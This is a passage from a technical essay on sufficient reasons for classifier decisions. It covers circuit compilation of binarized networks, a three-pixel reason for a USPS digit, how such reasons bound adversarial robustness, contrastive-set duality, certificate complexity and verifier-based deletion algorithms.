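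Repeating this check while discarding pixels one at a time gives one sufficient reason, though it may not be the smallest. To find the smallest, Shih and colleagues build a second diagram that contains all the sufficient reasons for the image. Each variable in this diagram has a third branch, "*", for when a reason leaves that pixel free.

The algorithm considers the pixels in order. Suppose the image has the label 1 and the next pixel is X. Let f1 and f0 be the functions that remain when X is 1 and when X is 0. A reason that does not include X has to guarantee the label for both values of X, so the algorithm looks for reasons for f1 AND f0. A reason that includes X only has to guarantee the label for the value X has in the image. The algorithm finds the reasons for that value, then removes any that also appear in the first group, because they do not need X. For an image with the label 0,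 it first swaps the two labels.

In the five-pixel image, the algorithm starts with pixel a. If a is 1, the label is 1 regardless of the other pixels, so {a} is a reason. If a is free, the remaining pixels have to satisfy (b AND c) OR (d AND NOT e), and the algorithm next considers b. With b free, the only reason is {d, e}. With b fixed at 1, the remaining function is c OR (d AND NOT e), whose reasons are {c} and {d, e}. The algorithm removes {d, e} because it is already a reason with b free, and adds b to {c} to get {b, c}. The finished diagram contains {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}. A single pass from the bottom of the diagram finds a path with the fewest fixed pixels, which is a smallest reason.

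A function can have exponentially many prime implicants, but a given image satisfies only a few of them, so considering only those saves a lot of work. For the classifier that predicts a politician's party from 16 votes, diagrams restricted in this way averaged 139 nodes, compared with 2,144 for diagrams of all prime implicants. The classifier's own OBDD has 630 nodes, although there are 65,536 possible voting records. Shih and colleagues found that 506 explanations are enough to account for every decision the classifier can make. Most involve ten or eleven votes, and none involves fewer than nine.

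We can also find sufficient reasons from what Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason for a decision, the most general condition that guarantees the label and refers only to values the image actually has. Its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons. Darwiche explains in a 2023 tutorial that we can compute the complete reason in linear time if the circuit is or-decomposable, meaning that the inputs to an or-gate never share a variable. In such a circuit, we replace every condition that the image fails to meet with 0.

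An OBDD becomes or-decomposable if we write each node as (NOT X OR f1) AND (X OR f0), which means the same as the usual form. Take the three-input neuron and the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. The conditions to replace are NOT A, NOT B and C. Working up through the four nodes of its diagram gives:

```
node 4 = NOT C
node 3 = B OR NOT C
node 2 = B AND NOT C
node 1 = (B OR NOT C) AND (A OR (B AND NOT C))
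```

Node 1 is the complete reason. Multiplying it out gives three sufficient reasons, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, so any two of the three inputs guarantee the output. The same replacement in the usual form of the OBDD would find only {A, B}, so the form of the circuit matters. A similar method for an SDD inverts the diagram for the opposite label, which swaps its and-gates with its or-gates.

Neither route makes the shortest reason easy to find in every case. The diagram of all the reasons can be much larger than the diagram it comes from, and Shih and colleagues don't guarantee that it can be built in linear time. A complete reason is quick to compute, but finding the smallest sufficient reason within it may take a long time. Darwiche notes that finding a shortest reason is hard even for decision trees, although finding any one sufficient reason takes only polynomial time for decision trees,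 OBDDs and some other tractable circuits.

### How far compilation reaches

The method depends on every signal in the network being 0 or 1. A ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, so we can't replace it with a circuit that has a single output wire. Grey-scale pixels cause a similar problem at the input, because a decision diagram would need 256 exits per node, one for each shade. A ReLU network's label for a black-and-white image is still a Boolean function of the pixels, so a circuit for it exists, but we can't build it neuron by neuron in this way.

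Even for networks that meet these conditions, compiling a circuit that supports counting is a harder kind of problem than searching for a single exception to a guarantee. Shi and colleagues accept that search-based methods, which answer one question at a time, scale better, but argue that compilation makes up for this by supporting more kinds of analysis.

Later researchers handled larger networks by restricting the weights. In a binarized neural network, every weight is +1 or −1, so a neuron's output depends only on whether at least k of its n inputs match their weights. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) turns such a neuron into a decision diagram with O((n − k) × k) nodes, because the diagram only has to track how many inputs have matched so far. For 784 inputs, (n − k) × k is at most about 154,000, whereas 2^(n/2) is 2^392. The program handled networks with 784 inputs, up to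 200 hidden neurons and four internal blocks of layers. An earlier method, which learned the diagram by querying the network, had handled 64 inputs and five hidden neurons.

The increase in size came with a restriction, because Zhang and colleagues build each diagram only for a chosen region, such as the images within a set number of pixel flips of a given image. Unlike the three pixels, a sufficient reason from such a diagram is guaranteed only within that region.

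Recent work on binarized networks has relied more on solvers, programs that search for a setting that satisfies a list of constraints. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe existing methods based on logical solving and counting as limited to toy networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. They tested their own tools on 960 problems about images close to a given one. For all 960, their solver decided whether any nearby image received a different label, taking at most 75 seconds per problem. Counting those images exactly was much harder. Within 5,000 seconds per problem, the exact counters Ganak and PBCount finished 424 problems and none, respectively.

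Their approximate counter finished 868. It repeatedly adds random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining solutions, counts the few that are left, and scales that count up to estimate the total. At the settings they used, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. This is useful for measuring how common exceptions are, but it can't prove sufficiency, because an estimate can't distinguish between every image keeping its label and all but one keeping it.

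Solvers can also find sufficient reasons directly. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) does this for networks whose neurons communicate through pulses over time. The first version of its method, based on pure logic, took hours to compute explanations. The second used a solver that handles whole-number arithmetic directly and was much faster.

Work on compilation has continued, but mainly for other classifiers. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) compile probabilistic classifiers with more than two classes directly into or-decomposable circuits, considerably faster than the previous method. Darwiche had argued in 2020 that researchers were discovering useful kinds of circuit faster than they were improving the compilers that produce them.

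Another option is to train a circuit from the start. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (2025) builds on differentiable logic networks, in which training selects one of the 16 possible two-input logic functions for each gate. The trained classifier consists entirely of gates and picks its label by a vote among groups of outputs, so there are no neurons to compile. But its gates can share inputs, so the circuit does not automatically have the structure that makes sufficient reasons easy to find. The paper suggests using solvers to verify the circuit.

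## Three pixels that guarantee a zero

Shi and colleagues trained the network behind the three-pixel result to tell zeros from ones in black-and-white USPS images. Its 3×3 and 2×2 filters reduce the 16×16 image to a 3×3 grid, and a single output neuron turns those nine values into a label. The network has no max-pooling because the convolutions already make the grid small enough. If each layer has only one filter, as the description suggests, the network has 25 trainable parameters, counting biases: ten in the first filter, five in the second, and ten in the output neuron.

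A step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so the usual training methods, which follow the slope of the error, can't learn from it. Shi and colleagues therefore trained the network with sigmoids and replaced them with steps afterward. This changes the function a little, since a neuron that used to output 0.6 now outputs 1, and the guarantees apply to the version with steps. The network reached 98.74% accuracy, and its SDD has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

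### The two reasons

Shi and colleagues took two correctly labelled test images, a zero and a one, and computed a smallest sufficient reason for each. The digits are white on a black background. The reason for the zero consists of three white pixels. The reason for the one is larger and fixes two white pixels in the centre and three patches of black pixels to the left and right, so it depends on empty background as well as the digit itself.

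For three pixels to be the minimum, no pair of pixels from that image can be sufficient. Only the 169 pixels in the top left 13×13 square can influence the output, so there are 14,196 pairs to rule out. Single pixels need no separate check, because adding a second pixel to a sufficient one would give a sufficient pair. Each check takes one pass through the compiled circuit. Even checking every pair in turn would take only about 400 million small steps, or a few seconds on a computer. Without the circuit, each check would mean searching among 2^167 images for an exception.

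Reasons for opposite labels always disagree on at least one pixel. All three pixels in the zero's reason are white, so at least one of them must be black in the other reason. That pixel lies inside one of the black patches off to the side, where a zero has ink and a one usually doesn't. It also follows that every image the network labels "one" has at least one of the three pixels black.

### One image in eight

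The three pixels are white in 2^253 of the 2^256 possible images, or about 1.4 × 10^76. The classifier labels all of these images "zero", including the completely white one. An image of random static, with each pixel set by a coin toss, therefore has at least a one in eight chance of being labeled "zero".

Of the 253 free pixels, 87 have no connection to the output and would be free in a sufficient reason for any image. More importantly, the remaining 166 do feed into the network but can't change the label once the three pixels are white. Ignoring the unconnected pixels, the share of possible images with those three white pixels is still one eighth (2^166 out of 2^169).

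The reason for the label "one" covers fewer images. It consists of three patches and two separate pixels, which make at least five pixels, so it covers at most one in 32 images. We can't work out from these shares how many images get each label in total, since other images have other reasons. But the network must label at least an eighth of all images "zero".

Shi and colleagues don't report how many other handwritten zeros in USPS have ink at all three pixels. Any that do have the same sufficient reason, because only the network and the three pixel values determine whether those values guarantee a zero and whether any two of them would be enough.

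### Fooling images

Shi and colleagues used the two reasons to make images that fool the network. They kept the three white pixels of the zero and filled in the others so that the picture looked like a one, but the network labelled it "zero". They then kept the fixed pixels of the one and drew a zero with the rest, and the network labelled it "one".

Attacks on image classifiers usually change an image, check the label and try again, and they may run out of time without finding anything. Here we know the label of the finished drawing before running the network, because the circuit has already shown that every image that matches the original zero on the three fixed pixels gets the label "zero", however we fill in the free pixels.

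Explanations without this guarantee can't be used in the same way. Shi and colleagues contrast theirs with Anchors, which looks for features that make the label highly likely when the other features vary according to some probability distribution. A careful drawing of the opposite digit could easily be one of the rare images that contain those features but get a different label.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the drawing will look like a one to a person. The drawing must have ink at the three fixed pixels, and at least one of those pixels was blank in the genuine image of a one. We could thicken or slant the stroke to include that pixel, or leave it as a stray speck. Fixing only three pixels leaves us plenty of freedom. If the reason had fixed most of the zero's ring and the hole inside it, every filling would still get the label "zero", but we would have no room to draw a legible one.

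The genuine zero and the fooling image have the same sufficient reason, even though the classifier labels only the genuine zero correctly. Someone who saw only the three pixels could not tell which image they came from.

### How three pixels can settle the output

Each of the nine neurons that feed the output neuron depends on a 5×5 patch of the image, its receptive field. It takes input from a 2×2 block of first-layer neurons, each of which takes input from a 3×3 window of pixels. Neighbouring windows start two pixels apart, so two side by side span five pixels. The patches cover rows 1–5, 5–9 and 9–13, and the same ranges of columns, so neighbouring patches share one row or column. Of the 169 pixels, 121 belong to one patch, 44 to two and 4 to four.

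The output neuron therefore receives only nine inputs, each 0 or 1, which can form 512 patterns. Three pixels guarantee "zero" if they exclude every pattern that would give "one". In the simplest case, each pixel forces one of the nine neurons on, and those three neurons outweigh the other six.

Shi and colleagues don't print the trained weights, so the example below uses made-up weights to show how three pixels can be enough in a network of this shape.

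```
first filter       second filter      output neuron

 0   1   0             1   1           −2   2  −2
−1   4  −1             1   1           −2   2  −2
 0   1   0                             −2   2  −2

bias −2               bias −1          bias −1
```

If the centre pixel of a window is white, the first-layer neuron's total is at least 4 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the neuron is on regardless of the eight surrounding pixels. (If the centre is black, the neuron is on only when the pixels above and below are white and the pixels to the left and right are black.) A second-layer neuron is on when at least one of its four inputs is on, so one white pixel at the centre of an input's window is enough to force the second-layer neuron on.

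The output neuron adds 2 for each active neuron in the middle column of the 3×3 grid and subtracts 2 for each active neuron in the outer columns. A vertical stroke down the middle gets the highest possible total, 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, and the label "one". A ring activates the outer neurons and gets the label "zero", so these weights classify typical zeros and ones correctly.

Suppose a zero has ink at three pixels: row 6, column 2; row 10, column 2; and row 6, column 12. Each is the centre of a window and forces a different outer neuron on. The output neuron's total is then at most 5 − 6 = −1, so the label is "zero" for any values of the other pixels. If we also let one of the three vary, the total can reach 5 − 4 = 1, and the label can change to "one".

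A reason for "one" takes more pixels with these weights. Three white pixels can force the three middle neurons on, bringing the total to 5 before any subtraction for the outer neurons. At most two of the six outer neurons may then be on, so the reason must force the other four off, which means keeping all four inputs of each one off. Six black pixels can do this for each neuron: the four window centres, plus two pixels that each lie between an upper and a lower centre. The whole reason has 3 + 4 × 6 = 27 pixels, white in the middle and black at the sides.

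The sufficient pixel set that Shi and colleagues found for their image of a one has a similar layout, and the mechanism may be similar too. A single pixel of ink can be enough to switch a neuron on, but keeping it off can require a whole patch of background.

Three pixels could also fix the trained network's label without forcing any hidden neuron, because neurons share pixels. A pixel on the border between patches can influence two or four of the nine neurons at once. The compiled circuit accounts for all of these possibilities. It also showed that one of the nine neurons has no effect on the label, so the output depends on at most eight.

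### Limits of the experiment

The guarantee for the displayed zero is exact, but the experiment shows little about how common such short reasons are. Shi and colleagues show reasons for only two images, both correctly labelled, and report no lengths for the rest of the test set, so three pixels might be typical of zeros in this network or unusually few. They mention similar results for other pairs of digits but give no figures.

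Zeros and ones are also easy to tell apart. A single neuron with its weights rounded to two digits reached 98.6% accuracy on the same task, almost as high as the convolutional network. The three pixels only have to rule out a one here, whereas in a network for all ten digits they would have to rule out nine other labels. Some sixes, eights and nines would probably have ink in the same places.

The network is tiny, and Shi and colleagues give only one network's reasons for zeros and ones, so we don't know how much those reasons depend on the random weights it started with. The effect could be large, since two networks with this architecture, trained from different seeds to tell ones from twos, differed greatly in robustness.

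### Later experiments

Darwiche described the result again in his 2020 survey, where he calls the three pixels "one of the sufficient reasons" for the label. He reused the image in his 2023 tutorial. Other researchers have since looked for sufficient reasons in digit networks, but the closest experiments differ from the original in several ways.

Zhang and colleagues tried to compile networks that classify all ten digits over all possible inputs, using MNIST images shrunk to a few pixels. Compiling a 36-pixel network, which was right only 27% of the time, took about three hours and nearly 153 million nodes. A 64-pixel network exceeded the eight-hour limit. For full-size images, their reasons hold only within a restricted region. Shi and colleagues' 256-pixel network was probably easier to compile because each of its neurons has at most nine inputs, whereas every first-layer neuron in Zhang's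 networks takes all the pixels.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* comes closer to the original guarantee, because its reasons hold whatever values the free pixels take. Its networks have one fully connected hidden layer and classify full-size MNIST images. Some distinguish only the digits 1, 5 and 9, while others distinguish all ten.

| Digits | Hidden neurons | Average pixels in a reason | Share of the 784 pixels |
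|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 8 | 98 | 12.5% |
| 1, 5, 9 | 16 | 214 | 27.3% |
| 1, 5, 9 | 32 | 164 | 20.9% |
| all ten | 32 | 280 | 36% |
| all ten | 64 | 432 | 55% |
| all ten | 128 | 437 | 56% |

These reasons contain far more than three pixels, partly because of the method. The search discards pixels one at a time, so it finds a sufficient reason but not necessarily the smallest. Each reason must also preserve which output neurons fire at a chosen moment, not just the label. A pixel that affects only a losing digit's neuron must therefore stay in the reason, even if it could never change the label. The paper leaves convolutional versions of these networks to future work.

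*EXP-CAM* (2025) uses a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. Sufficient reasons for this network typically included large connected regions of the digit. The paper's own method kept 1–2% of the pixels (roughly 8 to 16) while preserving the label and the network's confidence in it. The method finds these pixels by minimising a weighted sum of penalties, which does not prove that the label would stay the same under every change to the other pixels.

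## What a small sufficient reason implies about adversarial changes

An adversarial change is an alteration to an image chosen to make a classifier change its label. A sufficient reason for one label gives a way to make such a change to any image that has a different label.

Suppose k pixel values are a sufficient reason for the label c, so every image containing them has that label. Writing those values into any image with another label then changes its label to c. Some of the k pixels may already have the right values, so every image with another label is at most k pixel changes away from an image labelled c.

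The three white pixels from the previous section give k = 3. In any image that network labels "one", making all three pixels white changes the label to "zero". The robustness of an image is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes its label, so no image labelled "one" has a robustness above 3, whether it shows a handwritten one or static. An attacker can use the same three pixels every time without looking at the image.

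The bound limits the robustness of images labelled "one", so the zero that the three pixels came from may be much harder to change. A limit on the robustness of zeros has to come from a sufficient reason for "one". The example that Shi and colleagues displayed fixes at least five pixels, so it gives a limit of five pixels or more.

The same argument applies to grey-scale images, but it concerns only the number of pixels that change. Each of the k pixels might have to go all the way from black to white, so the change could be easy to see even when k is small.

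### Robust networks need long reasons

If it takes at least r flips to give an image the label c, then every sufficient reason for c disagrees with the image on at least r pixels, because flipping those pixels is enough to produce the label. Every sufficient reason for c therefore contains at least r pixels.

Shi and colleagues measured robustness in two networks that tell ones from twos and differ only in their random seeds.

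| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Mean robustness over all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Mean robustness over the test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The figures for all 2^256 images are exact. The method starts with every image that has a given label and removes those that a single pixel flip can move out of the group. The removed images have robustness 1. Repeating the step on the remaining images removes those with robustness 2, and so on until none are left. The compiled circuit performs each step on all the images at once and counts how many it removes. In the five-pixel network from earlier, the 23 images labelled 1 divide into 15 with robustness 1, seven with robustness 2 and one with robustness 3. All nine images labelled 0 have robustness 1, so the mean over all 32 images is 41/32, or about 1.3.

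Shi and colleagues don't report the lengths of sufficient reasons for Net 1 and Net 2, but their figures imply a minimum. For Net 1, some image is 27 pixel flips away from the nearest image with the opposite label. Every sufficient reason for that opposite label must therefore fix at least 27 pixels, so it covers at most one in 134 million images. The same argument gives a minimum of 13 pixels for Net 2, or at most one in 8,192 images. We can't tell from the figures which label each minimum applies to, and reasons for the other label could be much shorter.

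Low robustness does not imply short reasons. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 when the number of white pixels is odd. Flipping any pixel changes the label, so every image has robustness 1, but the only sufficient reason for an image is the set of all its pixels. So we can't conclude from Net 2's lower robustness that its reasons are shorter than Net 1's.

In both networks, a test digit's label is easier to change than the average image's. The mean of 11.77 flips for Net 1 mostly reflects images of static, while an average test digit changes its label after four or five well-chosen pixel flips. Shi and colleagues show a one and a two from the test set that each change label in Net 2 after a single flip.

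The more robust of two networks with similar accuracy is preferable because it copes better with noise and attacks, but robustness also makes explanations longer. If a network has at least one image of each label that takes 20 or more pixel changes to flip, then no sufficient reason for either label has fewer than 20 pixels. A three-pixel reason is easy to read, but it can exist only if every image with the opposite label can be flipped by changing at most three pixels.

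### Contrastive sets

The k-flip bound uses a reason for one label to change images with another. To see how an image's own sufficient reasons limit the ways its label can change, we need contrastive sets. A set C of pixels in an image x with label c is contrastive if we can change the label by changing only pixels in C:

```
for some image z:  z_i = x_i for all pixels i outside C,  and  f(z) ≠ c
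```

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that if an adversarial example changes k features, those features form a contrastive set of size k. The robustness of a black-and-white image is therefore the size of its smallest contrastive set.

A set of pixels is contrastive exactly when the pixels outside it are not sufficient. Every sufficient set therefore shares at least one pixel with every contrastive set. Otherwise, we could change the label without changing any pixel in the sufficient set. Conversely, any set that shares a pixel with every contrastive set is sufficient. If it weren't, the pixels outside it would form a contrastive set that shares no pixels with it.

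A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the sufficient reasons for a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa, so either collection determines the other. Their proof relies on a result by Raymond Reiter from the 1980s about finding the faulty parts of a device.

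The five-pixel network computes a OR (b AND c) OR (d AND NOT e). To change the label of the image with a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0, we have to make all three conditions false by switching off a, switching off b or c, and either switching off d or switching on e. The four ways to do this with the fewest changes give the minimal contrastive sets below. The other columns list the pixel that each set shares with each sufficient reason.

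| Contrastive set | Shared with {a} | Shared with {b, c} | Shared with {d, e} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, d} | a | b | d |
| {a, b, e} | a | b | e |
| {a, c, d} | a | c | d |
| {a, c, e} | a | c | e |

We can recover the reasons from the first column. Pixel a is in all four sets, so {a} is a hitting set. Without a, we have to hit {b, d}, {b, e}, {c, d} and {c, e}. If we leave out b, we need both d and e. If we leave out d, we need both b and c. So the only other minimal hitting sets are {b, c} and {d, e}. Choosing one pixel from each of the three reasons gives the four contrastive sets again.

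Any attack that changes the label of the zero with the three-pixel reason must therefore turn at least one of those three pixels black. None of the three is redundant, so for each one there is an attack that changes it and leaves the other two white. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature of any kind appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set. It is therefore never necessary to change a pixel that appears in no sufficient reason in order to change the label.

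As we saw earlier, a pixel that can change the label alone is in every sufficient reason. This is the simplest case of the duality, since such a pixel is a contrastive set by itself. In the blank five-pixel image, a and d are such pixels, and both of the image's sufficient reasons, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}, contain them. Likewise, every sufficient reason for either of the two fragile test images in Net 2 must include the pixel that Shi and colleagues flipped. Bassan and Katz extend the argument to contrastive pairs. Every reason must contain at least one pixel from each pair, and they use this to compute lower bounds on the size of a reason.

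An earlier duality theorem, from Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva's *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), is not tied to a particular image. They define an explanation of a label as a minimal list of pixel values that guarantees that label, and a counterexample as a minimal list that guarantees a different one. They prove that every explanation disagrees with every counterexample on at least one pixel, and that we can compute all the counterexamples from all the explanations, and vice versa.

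Ignatiev and colleagues illustrated the theorem with ReLU networks trained to tell fives from sixes in black-and-white MNIST images. For one five, they let 20 pixels vary and held the other 764 at their original values. The program found 20 one-pixel explanations, because keeping any one of the 20 pixels black guaranteed the label "five". It found only one counterexample, which turned all 20 white and changed the label to "six". For a six with seven variable pixels, it found seven one-pixel explanations, each keeping one pixel white, and one counterexample that turned all seven black. These one-pixel explanations are much weaker than the three-pixel reason, because they depend on hundreds of other pixels staying fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues restricted the search this way because there were so many explanations and counterexamples.

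### Certificates and sensitivity

Complexity theorists call a sufficient pixel set a certificate, meaning a set of input bits whose values determine the function's output. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Certification with an NP Oracle* that researchers in explainable machine learning call certificates "sufficient reasons". C(f, x) is the size of the smallest certificate for an image x, and the certificate complexity C(f) is the largest value of C(f, x) over all images. For the image of a zero in the previous section, C(f, x) is 3. That network's certificate complexity is at least 5, since the smallest reason for the displayed image of a one has at least five pixels.

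If C(f) is small, we can find the label of any image by reading only a few pixels. *Decision Trees* (Arora and Barak, 2006) proves that C(f)² pixels are always enough for a function with two labels. We pick a possible certificate for "zero" that fits what we have read so far, and read its remaining pixels. If they all match, the label is "zero". If not, every certificate for "one" now has at least one fewer pixel left to read, because it shares a pixel with the "zero" certificate we just checked. After C(f) rounds, we have read every pixel of any certificate for "one" that still fits, so we know the label. If every image in a network had a reason of three pixels or fewer, reading nine pixels would be enough to find any image's label, though which nine could depend on the values we read along the way.

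A poor search can return a large reason even when C(f) is small. Blanc and colleagues cite functions of n variables where every input has a certificate whose size grows only as fast as log n, but some input also has a minimal certificate whose size grows in proportion to n. But in monotone functions, where switching a variable on can never change the output from 1 to 0, every minimal certificate has at most C(f) variables.

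Two other quantities measure how easily a label changes. The sensitivity of f at x, written s(f, x), is the number of pixels that change the label when flipped alone. The block sensitivity, bs(f, x), is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of pixels such that flipping all the pixels in any one group changes the label. For black-and-white images, this is the largest number of non-overlapping contrastive sets. The highest values over all images are written s(f) and bs(f).

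A sufficient reason must contain a different pixel from each of these non-overlapping sets, so s(f, x) ≤ bs(f, x) ≤ C(f, x). Here are the values for two images in the five-pixel network:

| Image | Label | s(f, x) | bs(f, x) | C(f, x) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = c = d = 1, e = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| blank | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The image with the one-pixel reason, {a}, is the more robust of the two. The blank image is fragile because switching on pixel a gives any image the label 1.

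Noam Nisan proved an upper bound on the size of the smallest reason. In the version for a single image given by Saurabh (2019), in *Boolean function complexity*, it is

```
C(f, x) ≤ s(f) × bs(f, x)
```

To prove it, take as many non-overlapping minimal contrastive sets of x as possible. There are bs(f, x) of them, and together their pixels form a sufficient set. Otherwise we could change the label using only the remaining pixels, which would give us one more contrastive set that doesn't overlap the others.

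Each of these sets has at most s(f) pixels. Flipping a whole set changes the label, and because the set is minimal, flipping any one of its pixels back restores the original label. So in the altered image, flipping any single pixel in the set changes the label, and no image has more than s(f) such pixels. The sufficient set therefore has at most s(f) × bs(f, x) pixels.

If the smallest reason for an image x has 100 pixels, the inequality implies that s(f) and bs(f, x) can't both be below 10. Either x has at least ten separate groups of pixels that can each change its label, or some image, perhaps one that looks like static, has at least ten pixels that can each change its label alone.

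For nearly thirty years, nobody knew whether block sensitivity could be vastly larger than sensitivity. Hao Huang settled the question in 2019 with a result that implies bs(f) ≤ s(f)^4. Combined with Nisan's inequality, this means that every image has a reason of at most s(f)^5 pixels. The bound is too loose to be much use for small images. With s(f) = 3 it allows 243 pixels, hardly fewer than the 256 in a USPS digit. In *Nearly Tight Bounds on the Block Number of Boolean Functions*, Chakraborty and Gál (2026) say it is still open whether the exponent 4 can be lowered to 2. They also prove that no input has more than (6s)^s minimal sensitive blocks, where s = s(f). In a black-and-white image, these blocks are the minimal contrastive sets, so with s = 3 there are at most 5,832.

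### Adversarial patches

Writing fixed values into part of an image is also how an adversarial patch works. *IAP* (2025) gives the formula

```
x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ
```

Here x is the original image, δ contains the patch, and m is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the pixels underneath it and the rest of the image stays the same. If the classifier gave the altered image the attacker's chosen label for every possible x, the pixels of the patch would be a sufficient set for that label. The three white pixels are a patch of this kind, though they don't have to be next to each other.

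*IAP* makes a separate patch for each image. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes patches that work on many images, which is closer to an unrestricted guarantee. Most earlier attacks changed each pixel of one image by a small amount. Brown and colleagues instead trained a conspicuous patch on varied photographs, placing it at random positions, sizes and angles, to maximise the average log-probability of a chosen label. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the network labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patches were far more effective than pasting in a picture of a real toaster.

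The success rates come from inserting each patch into 400 randomly chosen test photographs at each size, which can't prove that a patch forces the label. Even if all 400 attempts had succeeded, we could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the patch fails on fewer than about 0.75% of such photographs. A sufficient set can't fail on any image, but its guarantee covers only fixed positions, while a patch can work in many. If we moved the three white pixels one column to the right, we would need a new proof that they are sufficient there.

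Attacks on a single image can be much smaller. Brown and colleagues cite work by Jiawei Su and others in which changing one pixel of a 32×32 colour photograph fooled a network on most images. When such an attack succeeds, the changed pixel belongs to every sufficient reason for the original label, if we count a pixel's three colour values as one feature. The attack does not show that the pixel's new value is a sufficient reason for the new label, since the same change might not affect how the network labels another photograph.

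*PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a certifiably robust defence that works with any image classifier. Certifying an image against patches of a given size requires proving that no contrastive set fits inside such a patch, wherever it is placed. If all the pixels of a small sufficient reason fit inside one patch, an attacker can write them into any image, so no image with a different label can be certified.

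## Finding and checking sufficient pixels in ordinary networks

Compiling a network neuron by neuron requires every signal to be 0 or 1. Most digit classifiers take grey-scale pixels and use ReLU, so researchers usually check candidate sets one at a time with a verifier, a program that proves the network's label cannot change over a set of inputs, finds an input where it does, or gives up. The guarantee still covers every way of filling in the free pixels, but each can now take any shade of grey.

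### One query for each candidate set

A query to a verifier consists of a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The verifier searches for an input that meets both conditions. Suppose a network labels an image x "seven" and we want to know whether a set S of its pixels is sufficient. We ask for an image z such that:

```
z_i = x_i                  for every pixel i in S
0 ≤ z_i ≤ 1                for every other pixel
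score_j(z) ≥ score_7(z)    for some digit j other than 7
```

If the verifier proves that no such image exists, S is sufficient. Any such image it finds is a counterexample to the sufficiency of S. Bassan and Katz use queries of this form, and Ignatiev and colleagues use general-purpose solvers to answer the same question.

The query lets a free pixel take any real value from 0 to 1, but an image file usually stores only 256 shades. A proof of sufficiency therefore covers every image the file can store. The check can still reject a set that is sufficient for all those images, because the counterexample may use a shade the file can't store.

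Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through a network with two pixels and one ReLU neuron, whose output is max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5). The label is 1 if the output is above 0. Their pixels are black or white, but the example also works with shades of grey. For the image with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, fixing x1 keeps x1 + x2 − 0.5 between 0.5 and 1.5, so the label is always 1. If we fix only x2, the sum can fall to −0.5 and the label is 0 whenever x1 is 0.5 or less, so {x1} is the only sufficient reason.

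### Bounds and cases

In a larger network, a verifier can calculate ranges layer by layer. Each free pixel has the range 0 to 1, and each fixed pixel has a single value. To find the lowest total a neuron might reach, the verifier takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The opposite choices give the highest total. ReLU replaces any negative end of the range with 0, and the result is an input range for the next layer. If the score for "seven" is higher than every other score even in the worst case, the set is sufficient.

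These ranges are often too wide because the calculation treats a neuron's inputs as independent, even when they depend on the same pixels. Suppose p is the only free pixel, and the correct label's lead over its only rival is:

```
h1   = max(0, 2p − 1)
h2   = max(0, 1 − 2p)
lead = 1.5 − h1 − h2
```

Both h1 and h2 range from 0 to 1, so the calculated minimum lead is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and this bound doesn't rule out a change of label. But h1 and h2 can't both be 1, because h1 reaches 1 only when p is 1 and h2 only when p is 0. Splitting the first ReLU into two cases gives a tighter bound. If 2p − 1 is at least 0, then h2 is 0 and the lead is at least 0.5. If 2p − 1 is negative, then h1 is 0 and the lead is again at least 0.5. So the label stays the same for every value of p.

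In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier splits another neuron whenever the bounds fail to settle a case, then tries again on the two smaller cases. Once it has split every neuron, each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and linear programming can find the exact minimum lead.

A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2^n cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and a trillion for 40. Usually, many neurons don't need splitting because their totals stay on one side of 0, and a good bound can rule out many cases at once. Freeing more pixels widens the ranges and leaves more neurons to split, so queries tend to get slower as the fixed set shrinks.

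Ignatiev and colleagues give the cases to a mixed integer linear programming solver, which handles linear constraints on both real and whole numbers. They write each neuron's total as y − s, where y is the neuron's output and s is how far the total falls below 0. Neither y nor s can be negative, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 selects the case by forcing one of them to be 0. In the two-pixel network, a total of 0.5 gives y = 0.5 and s = 0, while a total of −0.5 gives y = 0 and s = 0.5. The solver searches over these 0-or-1 variables and the pixel values at the same time.

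Some verifiers are complete, meaning they would always reach an answer given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. In practice, they often have numerical tolerances and time limits, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*.

### The deletion algorithm

The deletion algorithm uses such queries to find a sufficient reason. It starts with every pixel fixed, then goes through the pixels in some order, checking whether the label is still guaranteed if that pixel is freed too. If so, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it permanently. A 28×28 image takes 784 queries. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the method to early-1990s work on contradictory constraints, and note that Leslie Valiant used the same general algorithm in 1984.

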